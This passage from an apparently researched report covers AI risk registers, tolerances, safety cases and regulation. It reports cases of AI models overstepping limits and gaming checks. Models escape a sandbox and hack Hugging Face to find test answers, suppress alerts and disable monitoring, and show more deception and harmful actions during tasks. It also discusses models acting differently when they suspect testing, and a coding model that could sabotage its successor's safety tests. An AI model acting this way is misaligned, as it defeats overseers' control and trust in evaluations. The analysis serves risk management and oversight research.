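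For the November work, Anthropic gave METR much more access, including extensive non-public data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but outsiders can check only part of its reasoning. METR also published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

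### Models that suspect they are being tested

Anthropic's argument depends partly on how its models behave in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected nothing in 1,000 test scenarios, the testers would expect to see about 20 failures. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 40 scenarios would show its ordinary behaviour, and the testers would have a 45% chance of seeing no failures. They might then report a perfect score from 1,000 scenarios after learning about as much as they would from 40.

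A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way in real use, because it might suspect tests there too and behave well for the same reason. It is also better for a model to write down its suspicion than to keep it hidden, because researchers can then read it. But the company still has to know how the model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved, and the natural evidence is its record in real use. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared in public.

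AISI tested a newer model than the ones in the August risk report, so the result doesn't overturn that rating. It is more relevant to Mythos 5.2, whose risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour Anthropic also rated low in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. According to the article, Anthropic says this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict. A careful assessor could keep the same best estimate of the risk but should widen the uncertainty range around it.

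The argument from limited capability is less vulnerable, but a model that recognised a test of its abilities could still fail on purpose. To hide those abilities from a company that uses it for research every day, it would also have to hold back in that work, which would be harder. Holding back in research is the first of Anthropic's eight pathways.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow people or other AI systems to catch a model doing something undesirable. They found many of these weakening, some faster than they had expected.

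### Whether the ratings stop anything

The clearest case of a safety finding stopping a release is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

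A company that tracked only lawsuits and fines might have released the model with a warning in the terms of service. But deception and unauthorised actions also make a product worse, so commercial and legal motives may also have favoured withholding it. It is also unclear whether the framework triggered the decision, since OpenAI's 2025 version set no threshold for deception. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the finding kept one product off the market but left the company without a new release for only a month or so. OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

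In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced Anthropic's 30 November decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues.

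Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the policy's two commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. The delay therefore looks more like a choice by executives than the result of a threshold. Its effect on the wider danger may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The difference is presumably due largely to other developers' work and Anthropic's own smaller projects, which would continue during the delay.

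The estimate measures the delay against the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, which is a harder test than whether Anthropic's next model will be safer. Six weeks spent fixing a weakness in monitoring could reduce the danger from that model even if the rest of the industry did not slow down. The delay was also a sacrifice for the company, and Amodei listed others in the reply to Calvin, including strict biological filters and a delay to the first Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made real sacrifices but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

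### What departing staff say about the companies

Some people who have seen the internal process are not reassured. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk. This was Hubinger's personal view, not the company's answer to Coxon.

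Hubinger's two statements help explain what a "low" rating covers. Anthropic rates the models it has on a particular date, which its policy allows to be up to 30 days before publication. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade would come mostly from models that don't exist yet. The risk report could therefore be right about current models for several editions and still be wrong in a later one.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries some weight because he led the reports, but a general complaint about culture doesn't show that any particular rating was wrong. In its defense, OpenAI could cite the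 model it had shelved a few days or weeks earlier.

Anthropic has explained its own incidents differently in documents for different readers. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Calvin's criticisms, the company told Congress in a letter that cases of Claude breaking into outside systems were best understood as a "consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. A risk officer who relied on the letter would have assigned the problem only to whoever sets up the tests, when by the later account it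 also belonged to the people who train the model.

### Whether these risks reach the board's own register

Catastrophic risks reach the boards of some developers. Anthropic's directors receive every risk report along with the internal feedback on it, and OpenAI's 2025 framework gave a board committee the power to oversee safety decisions. But these safety documents are separate from the ERM process that brings ordinary business risks to the board. Anthropic's policy does not mention an enterprise risk register or an audit committee, and no public document from the developers discussed here appears to connect the safety documents to ERM.

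The nearest thing to a link with conventional corporate risk management is in security. On a web page about its policy, Anthropic (2026) reproduces non-binding plans from 2024 for an "Executive Risk Council", sponsored by senior executives, to oversee its security programmes. The council would follow ISO 27001, an information security standard, and check the programmes against regulations, contracts and internal policies. Its remit would include the theft of a model's weights, which could be catastrophic. The plans did not cover misaligned models or people using Claude to make weapons, and did not specify whether the council would keep a risk register or report to the board.

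## Registers redesigned to hold catastrophic and misalignment risks

A developer could connect its safety documents to its ordinary risk management by changing what each register entry must contain. SaferAI, the French non-profit linked to the scoring of twelve companies' frameworks, has published a detailed design for this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the register but builds each entry around a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed.

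### Setting the limit before scoring anything

Staff who keep an ordinary register score their risks and then decide which ones need attention. Under the SaferAI design, they would start with the limit:

1. The company states a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a size of harm per year.
2. Its staff describe, step by step, how a model could cause that harm.
3. They choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how large the danger is, such as a model's score on hacking tasks.
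4. They choose key control indicators, which are measurable signs of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month.
5. They pair the two, so that once the danger reaches one threshold, the safeguards must reach another.
6. If the safeguards can't reach theirs, development stops until they can.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. In a simplified version, let *n* be the number of dangerous attempts expected each year, which rises with the model's abilities, and let *c* be the share that the safeguards stop. The company stays within a tolerance of *T* successful attempts a year only if:

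***n* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *T***

Suppose a company's limit, *T*, is 0.01 successful attempts a year. If the model's abilities imply one attempt a year, the safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts. If the best available safeguards stop only 95%, the company can allow no more than 0.2 attempts a year, which probably means a less capable model. If it goes ahead with the original model, it has in effect accepted 0.05 successful attempts a year, five times its stated limit. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already choose a tolerance through the safeguards they adopt, but that most outsiders can't tell what it is.

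In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, must reach level 3 on a scale of security against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Real models soon scored about that high. Murray, Quarks and colleagues report in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored about 20%, and that by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 55% and 60%. A developer that waited for the test result before improving its security would probably have been too late. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when release deadlines put less pressure on their decisions.

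The paper uses aviation as a model for setting risk tolerances. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. One of the paper's sample tolerances for AI is at most a 10% chance each year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This looks far looser than the aviation limit partly because that limit applies to each plane. If 10,000 planes were always in the air, an industry that exactly met the limit would have such a failure about once every 11 years. An AI developer would therefore have to say whether its tolerance covers one model, all its models or the whole industry.

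Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, since it represents the risk society will accept. Until regulators do, they want each developer to consult the public, then set and document its own tolerance.

For each risk, the register would then record an owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards for the company's most dangerous model, both sets of indicators and how they are paired, and a plan with deadlines and resources. A chief risk officer would challenge the owners' decisions but would not own any risks. All employees would have access to up-to-date information on each risk. That access would be hard to reconcile with the lawyer-controlled assessments described earlier.

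### A second register for harm to everyone

A risk tolerance does little to protect the public if the company measures it in lost revenue. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives ISO/IEC Guide 51 priority over ISO 31000. Guide 51 is a safety guide that defines risk by harm to people, as the medical device standard does. A developer could make the same choice without abandoning ERM by keeping two registers, one for its own losses and one for harm to people.

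The same event could then appear in both registers. If a spy stole a model's weights, the business register would list the lost intellectual property, and the harm register would list the attacks the thieves or their customers might carry out. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish losses to a developer from losses to society, and warn that mixing the two would make an analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

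Staff would need a clear rule for which risks go in which register. Chin proposes classifying risks by "reach", which separates harm to those involved in an activity from harm to third parties. Chin puts chemical and biological attacks in the first group, but most victims of a released pathogen would have had nothing to do with the model or the attacker. A company that copied this classification could leave its worst scenario out of the harm register.

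Having two registers also means that directors again have two lists with no common scale. Tolerances, or limits on acceptable harm, partly solve this problem. Directors could first reject any plan that breaches a limit in the harm register, then compare the remaining plans by cost and profit. They would still have to judge how much money a life is worth, but they would do so when setting the limit rather than in the week of a product launch.

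The limit has to cover the total risk, or staff could stay under it by splitting one danger into several entries, as they can with a matrix. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly accept risks one at a time and leave the combined risk unstated. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the risk tolerance as a budget divided among the scenarios, so that allowing more risk from coding abilities leaves less for everything else.

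### Scenarios in place of single scores

To use such a budget, staff need estimates they can add up, and a score of 5 out of 25 doesn't provide them. A scenario model estimates the harm step by step, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor meltdowns. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) stresses that the scenario must make sense before anyone adds numbers.

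The steps show where a better AI model would matter. An attack might have three steps that depend on information, each with a 50% chance of success, and one physical step with a 0.1% chance. It would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. An AI model that made the three information steps certain would raise this to one in 1,000, and further advice could not raise it more. If automated laboratories then raised the physical step's chance of success to 10%, the attack would succeed one time in ten. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the general point that physical bottlenecks can limit total risk, and warns that laboratory automation could turn some of them into problems that AI can help with.

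Multiplying separate estimates can also mislead. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models treat the steps as independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so several estimates will be too low at the same time.

Misalignment is harder still. Carlucci and colleagues think the numerical method breaks down for loss of control over AI because past cases are lacking, there is no accepted way to divide the risk into steps, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. They recommend systems engineering methods for finding ways a set of controls can fail even when every part works as designed.

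### Asking experts for ranges

The cyberattack study is the most detailed trial so far of how to collect estimates where records are missing. For a scenario in which criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts estimated up to ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons with a facilitator and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew values from the ranges and combined them into a range for the total damage.

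A range can change what a board does. A best guess of a 0.5% yearly chance looks acceptable against a tolerance of 1%, but if the experts' range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the company can't show that the risk is within that tolerance.

The experts' ranges varied in quality. The researchers checked whether experts were less sure of estimates that were far from the group's, as they usually should be. The correlation between distance from the group and uncertainty was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having ignored that value. The process also took weeks or months per scenario.

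Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play experts with different backgrounds in the study's other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Jackson and colleagues add that this use of AI is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. That would be an especially serious weakness in an entry on misalignment.

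*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports a smaller exercise closer to misalignment. Eight experts estimated how much more likely people would be to make a decision that undermines their control if they had access to a scheming AI system rather than an honest one. The paper notes that a more misaligned model might also write more vulnerable code, so people would face the dangerous decision more often. An estimate of the model's persuasiveness would miss that part of the risk.

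### Safety cases

A safety case gives the justification that an expert's range lacks. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases as complementary to risk models, which supply the pathways and estimates that a safety case uses to argue for a decision. A register entry could summarise the argument and link to the full version.

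*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's deployed models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. For each pathway to catastrophe, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and other factors. Some of the evidence was strong against plots that need long, reliable and hidden work, but weaker against harm from a single action.

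*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an exercise that took six months of analysis, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine pathways. Working with a real deployment also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. According to METR, Anthropic was also rating the strength of each mitigating factor by early 2026. These ratings let a reviewer dispute one safeguard at a time, which is difficult with a single overall rating of "low".

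Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood hazards, and an argument about known pathways to harm can't rule out unknown ones. A long, careful safety case may therefore create a false sense of safety.

### One misalignment risk written two ways

An AI model could realistically write much of a lab's code, including the tests that will help decide whether its successor is safe. In a risk summary for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that staff used the model heavily for coding. Anthropic had also seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, though it did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

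A conventional register might cover the danger with the row below. The values in both of the next two tables are illustrative.

| Field | Conventional row |
|---|---|
| Risk | AI coding tool introduces errors into internal software |
| Consequence | Rework, delayed release, damage to reputation |
| Likelihood × impact | 3 × 3 = 9, medium |
| Measures | Human code review; staff training |
| Residual risk | 2 × 2 = 4, low |
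| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Review | Yearly |

This entry is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but it leaves out the possibility that the model introduces a flaw on purpose. The low residual score is justified only if reviewers would catch a deliberately hidden flaw as often as an accidental one.

Carlucci and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that score. They used public documents to reconstruct the controls around a coding agent at a generic AI developer. The monitoring software reviews the agent's work after a session ends, so its warning may arrive after the code is already in use. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation along with the code, and may check only that the two match instead of judging the code independently. When a new model replaces the old one, the monitors are still calibrated for the old one. As the agent's work accumulates, its biases become part of the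 tests and examples that people use to recognise a problem. These failures don't require a hostile model, but the researchers had no operational data to confirm that they happen at any real company.

A redesigned entry could take account of these weaknesses.

| Field | Redesigned entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The coding model deliberately weakens a test meant to catch dangerous behaviour in its successor |
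| Pathway | The checks miss the flaw; the successor passes the test; staff give it wide access; it sabotages research or critical systems |
| Harm | Up to mass deaths, counting everyone; the company's losses go in the business register |
| Tolerance | At most a 1% chance a year that a deliberate flaw enters the safety code unnoticed |
| Risk indicators | Number of changes the model makes to safety code; share that contain deliberate flaws (experts' range: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000) |
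| Control indicator | Share of planted flaws that the checks catch before the code enters use |
| Paired thresholds | Up to 10,000 changes a year: catch 90%. Up to 50,000: catch 98%. Above that: no access |
| Owner | Head of alignment, by name, with a deputy |
| Decision | If the checks fall below the threshold, the owner removes the model's access to safety code that day, and the successor's release waits until people have rechecked its tests |
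| Review | Monthly, and before each change of model |

The thresholds follow from the earlier formula. At the top of the experts' range, 10,000 changes a year would contain an average of 0.1 deliberate flaws. Checks that catch 90% of flaws would let through an average of 0.01 a year, which is roughly a 1% chance of missing at least one. At 50,000 changes a year, the average rises to 0.5, and the checks must catch 98% to keep that chance at roughly 1%.

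The tolerance applies to the flaw because the lab has a better chance of measuring the flaw than the catastrophe. Campos and colleagues allow this kind of limit, which attaches a probability to a scenario described in words. If an unnoticed flaw had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a disaster that killed 10 million people, a lab operating at its limit would still be accepting an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Directors who saw that figure, which the conventional row would not include, might find it intolerable and lower the limit.

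The decision field addresses a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' published documents. The documents describe the authority to pause or restrict a model but don't name who holds it. They also identify someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Such people may exist inside the companies.

### Which numbers in the entry a lab could check

The lab could measure the control indicator fairly well. Staff would hide known flaws among real changes and count how many the checks caught. If they planted about 150 and the checks caught every one, they could be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 98% of such flaws. The main doubt is whether flaws planted by people are as hard to find as those a capable model would write.

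The estimated share of deliberate flaws has much weaker evidence behind it. To be 95% confident that the share is below 1 in 100,000, the lab would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a single deliberate flaw, and even those would prove little if the model recognised them as tests. The result also depends heavily on which estimate the lab uses. With a middle estimate of 1 in a million, the formula would have allowed 10,000 changes a year with no checks.

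A more cautious lab could drop the estimate and assume that the model will try once a year. The checks would then have to catch 99% of flaws, and to show that they do, staff would need to plant about 300 flaws and have the checks catch every one. This makes the entry depend mostly on something the lab can test, but it requires more checking than a well-behaved model would need.

Researchers are also looking for better risk indicators. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tested a loss-of-control score on 13 frontier models by placing each one in contained simulations of a loss of control, with 20 versions of every scenario. The correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. That is promising, but with 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The score may help a lab notice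 that a new model is worse than the last one, but it doesn't measure how often either would cause harm outside a simulation, which the lab needs to know to apply a risk tolerance.

### Thresholds that rest on weak models

The difficulty with the coding entry is general. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and the model is meant to prevent the events that would test it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the cyberattack study, calls the field "still in its infancy". Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

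The estimates may also be too low. A scenario model covers only the scenarios someone thought of, so workshop participants suggested that many current models give lower bounds on risk, but a company that wants to prove its risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because each new step needs another poorly supported estimate and can make the result look more accurate than it is.

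These models are better suited to comparing safeguards than to estimating total damage. Two teams' damage estimates might differ tenfold, and the teams might still agree that checking code before it is used would reduce the risk more than training the reviewers. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. A developer could therefore use its scenario models now to decide how to spend its safety budget, while being much more skeptical of any claim that its risk is within tolerance.

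Frontier developers mostly avoid the problem by tying their thresholds to capability instead of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers also often leave out a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failed safeguards or later improvements to the model. In the coding example, a lab that needed to catch 98% of flaws might add a margin by requiring 99%.

A fixed tolerance does have a clear advantage over another common practice, judging a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline such as a rival's model or the company's previous one. Ziosi and colleagues cite the worry that this practice could produce a "boiling frog" effect. If each release were 20% riskier than the last and the company accepted every increase as small, the risk would be about six times as high after ten releases. A fixed limit would block the first release that exceeded it.

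### Filling in the new form defensively

With a better form, staff can still protect themselves by choosing a generous tolerance, describing a narrow scenario or planting flaws that any reviewer would spot. Every field would have a number and the checks would always pass.

The same thing can happen without any intention to deceive. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls might drift over months as staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision seems sensible, but together they weaken the controls. The researchers suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the volume of AI-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. The entry could include these figures as further control indicators.

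A written tolerance also creates legal exposure. A plaintiff's lawyer would read a sentence like "At most a 1% chance a year" to jurors like those Viscusi studied. The company's lawyers might well prefer the conventional row until the company could show that the entry with the tolerance had once led it to withdraw a model.

The new fields make evasion easier to notice, because a lab can list "ongoing monitoring" as a measure in an ordinary register but can't use it as a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues also want a register to record the assumptions behind each risk, how staff identified it and every later change. If the lab lowered its threshold from 98% to 90% a week before a launch, a director or an outside reviewer could still see the old figure and ask about it.

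None of these trials followed a developer that used a complete entry of this kind to decide whether to release a model. The cyberattack study tested the estimates, Anthropic's pilot tested the argument, and the loss-of-control score could serve as one indicator. No one has tested whether an owner would remove a model's access on the day the checks failed, with a launch approaching and colleagues relying on the model.

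## Laws, auditors, outside reviewers and insurers as checks

An employee who ought to withdraw a model in launch week may hesitate, especially if nobody outside the team will ask about it. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have adopted rules that require developers to write about catastrophic risk and show regulators some of that writing. Auditors, on-site inspectors, employees and insurers could also check risk register entries. Other industries have tried all of these checks, so there is some evidence on how each one works and fails.

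### What the laws make developers write down

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models because of the models' "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

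Like SaferAI's design, the Code requires a signatory to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if it meets that standard. But the company sets the standard itself. According to the law firm BCLP, the company must send a report on the risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, before releasing a model. It must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that its risk process works. This last rule is loose, since it includes internal and external auditors only "if available", according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

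The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

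Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These quarterly summaries may be the closest thing to a register entry that US law requires AI developers to submit, but they are confidential.

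New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The law firm Davis Polk puts the act's threshold at more than 50 people, as in California. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 100, the figure in the original bill. The Illinois law is similar but adds a yearly outside audit.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Four named risks, with no minimum size | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Nearly the same as California | Same as California |
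| Regular records | Report to the AI Office before release | Public framework and assessments; confidential summaries on internal use | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Public framework and assessments; yearly audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
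| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Starts in January 2027 | Starts in January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

All four definitions count harm to people outside the company, whether or not those people could sue, which is an improvement on a register that measures everything in lost revenue. But the US definitions set a minimum with no scale above it, so an accident that kills 60 people and one that kills everyone are both "catastrophic". The top band of a risk matrix has the same flaw. The term "single incident" also fits badly with a gradual loss of control. None of the US laws requires a developer to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

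Congress may suspend or override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to suspend such laws for three years. A Senate draft would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

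### A break-in that California's law missed

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had reasoned that it might be storing the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

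An event like this should change a register's entry on loss of control. But California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

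The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state could perhaps have argued that the exception applied. Still, a company lawyer with 15 days to decide whether to report such an event would have a respectable case for not reporting it.

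The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the hack better, but the Commission's enforcement powers only began on 2 August. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to rely heavily on what the companies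 tell it.

### Safety records as evidence in court

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, both much older legal grounds than SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

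If that is right, legal pressure uncovered about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had volunteered, though the state still didn't get everything it wanted. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. These are the state's claims, and no court has ruled on them.

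The count of 80 has become evidence against OpenAI, as have some of its voluntary disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI developer might now advise engineers to stop calling such events "loss of control", as General Motors discouraged the word "defect".

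OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, and that it has published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Its objection to being singled out has some force, because a competitor with just as many containment failures that disclosed none would have given the attorney general much less to quote. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures.

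The suit's potential cost is hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A risk officer could therefore justify almost any impact rating for this lawsuit, as is typical of register entries.

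### Whether a legal duty improves the entries

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer is safer being honest and wrong than being dishonest. But the law also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which creates an opposing incentive to promise less. For example, a company that promised to retest every model within 30 days would break the law if it missed that deadline, but it could hardly do so if it had only promised to retest "as appropriate".

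There is already some evidence of the second effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. Fortune reported that OpenAI disagreed and considered the framework's wording ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore helped OpenAI in its first public dispute over the law. Anthropic's compliance document, which Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker than its voluntary policy, fits the same pattern. Two cases can't show how common this is, and a company might write a short compliance document simply because the law requires less than its own policy covers.

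California's and New York's fines are probably too small to have much effect in either direction. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in turnover up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum. If legal duties change what developers write, the change should be clearest in their reports to the EU's AI Office, but those are mostly confidential too.

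The laws may be worth having even if the entries stay bland, because regulators can use poor records to ask better questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

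### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors can look at how a company produced the information it sends to a regulator, who sees only the result. They work for the company but report to the board instead of to the managers they check. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that they could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and be a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors are good enough to spot a problem.

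Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work into three levels. In the earlier example of a model that writes safety code, an auditor might:

- check whether the lab's tests really measure the model's willingness to sabotage code (the model level)
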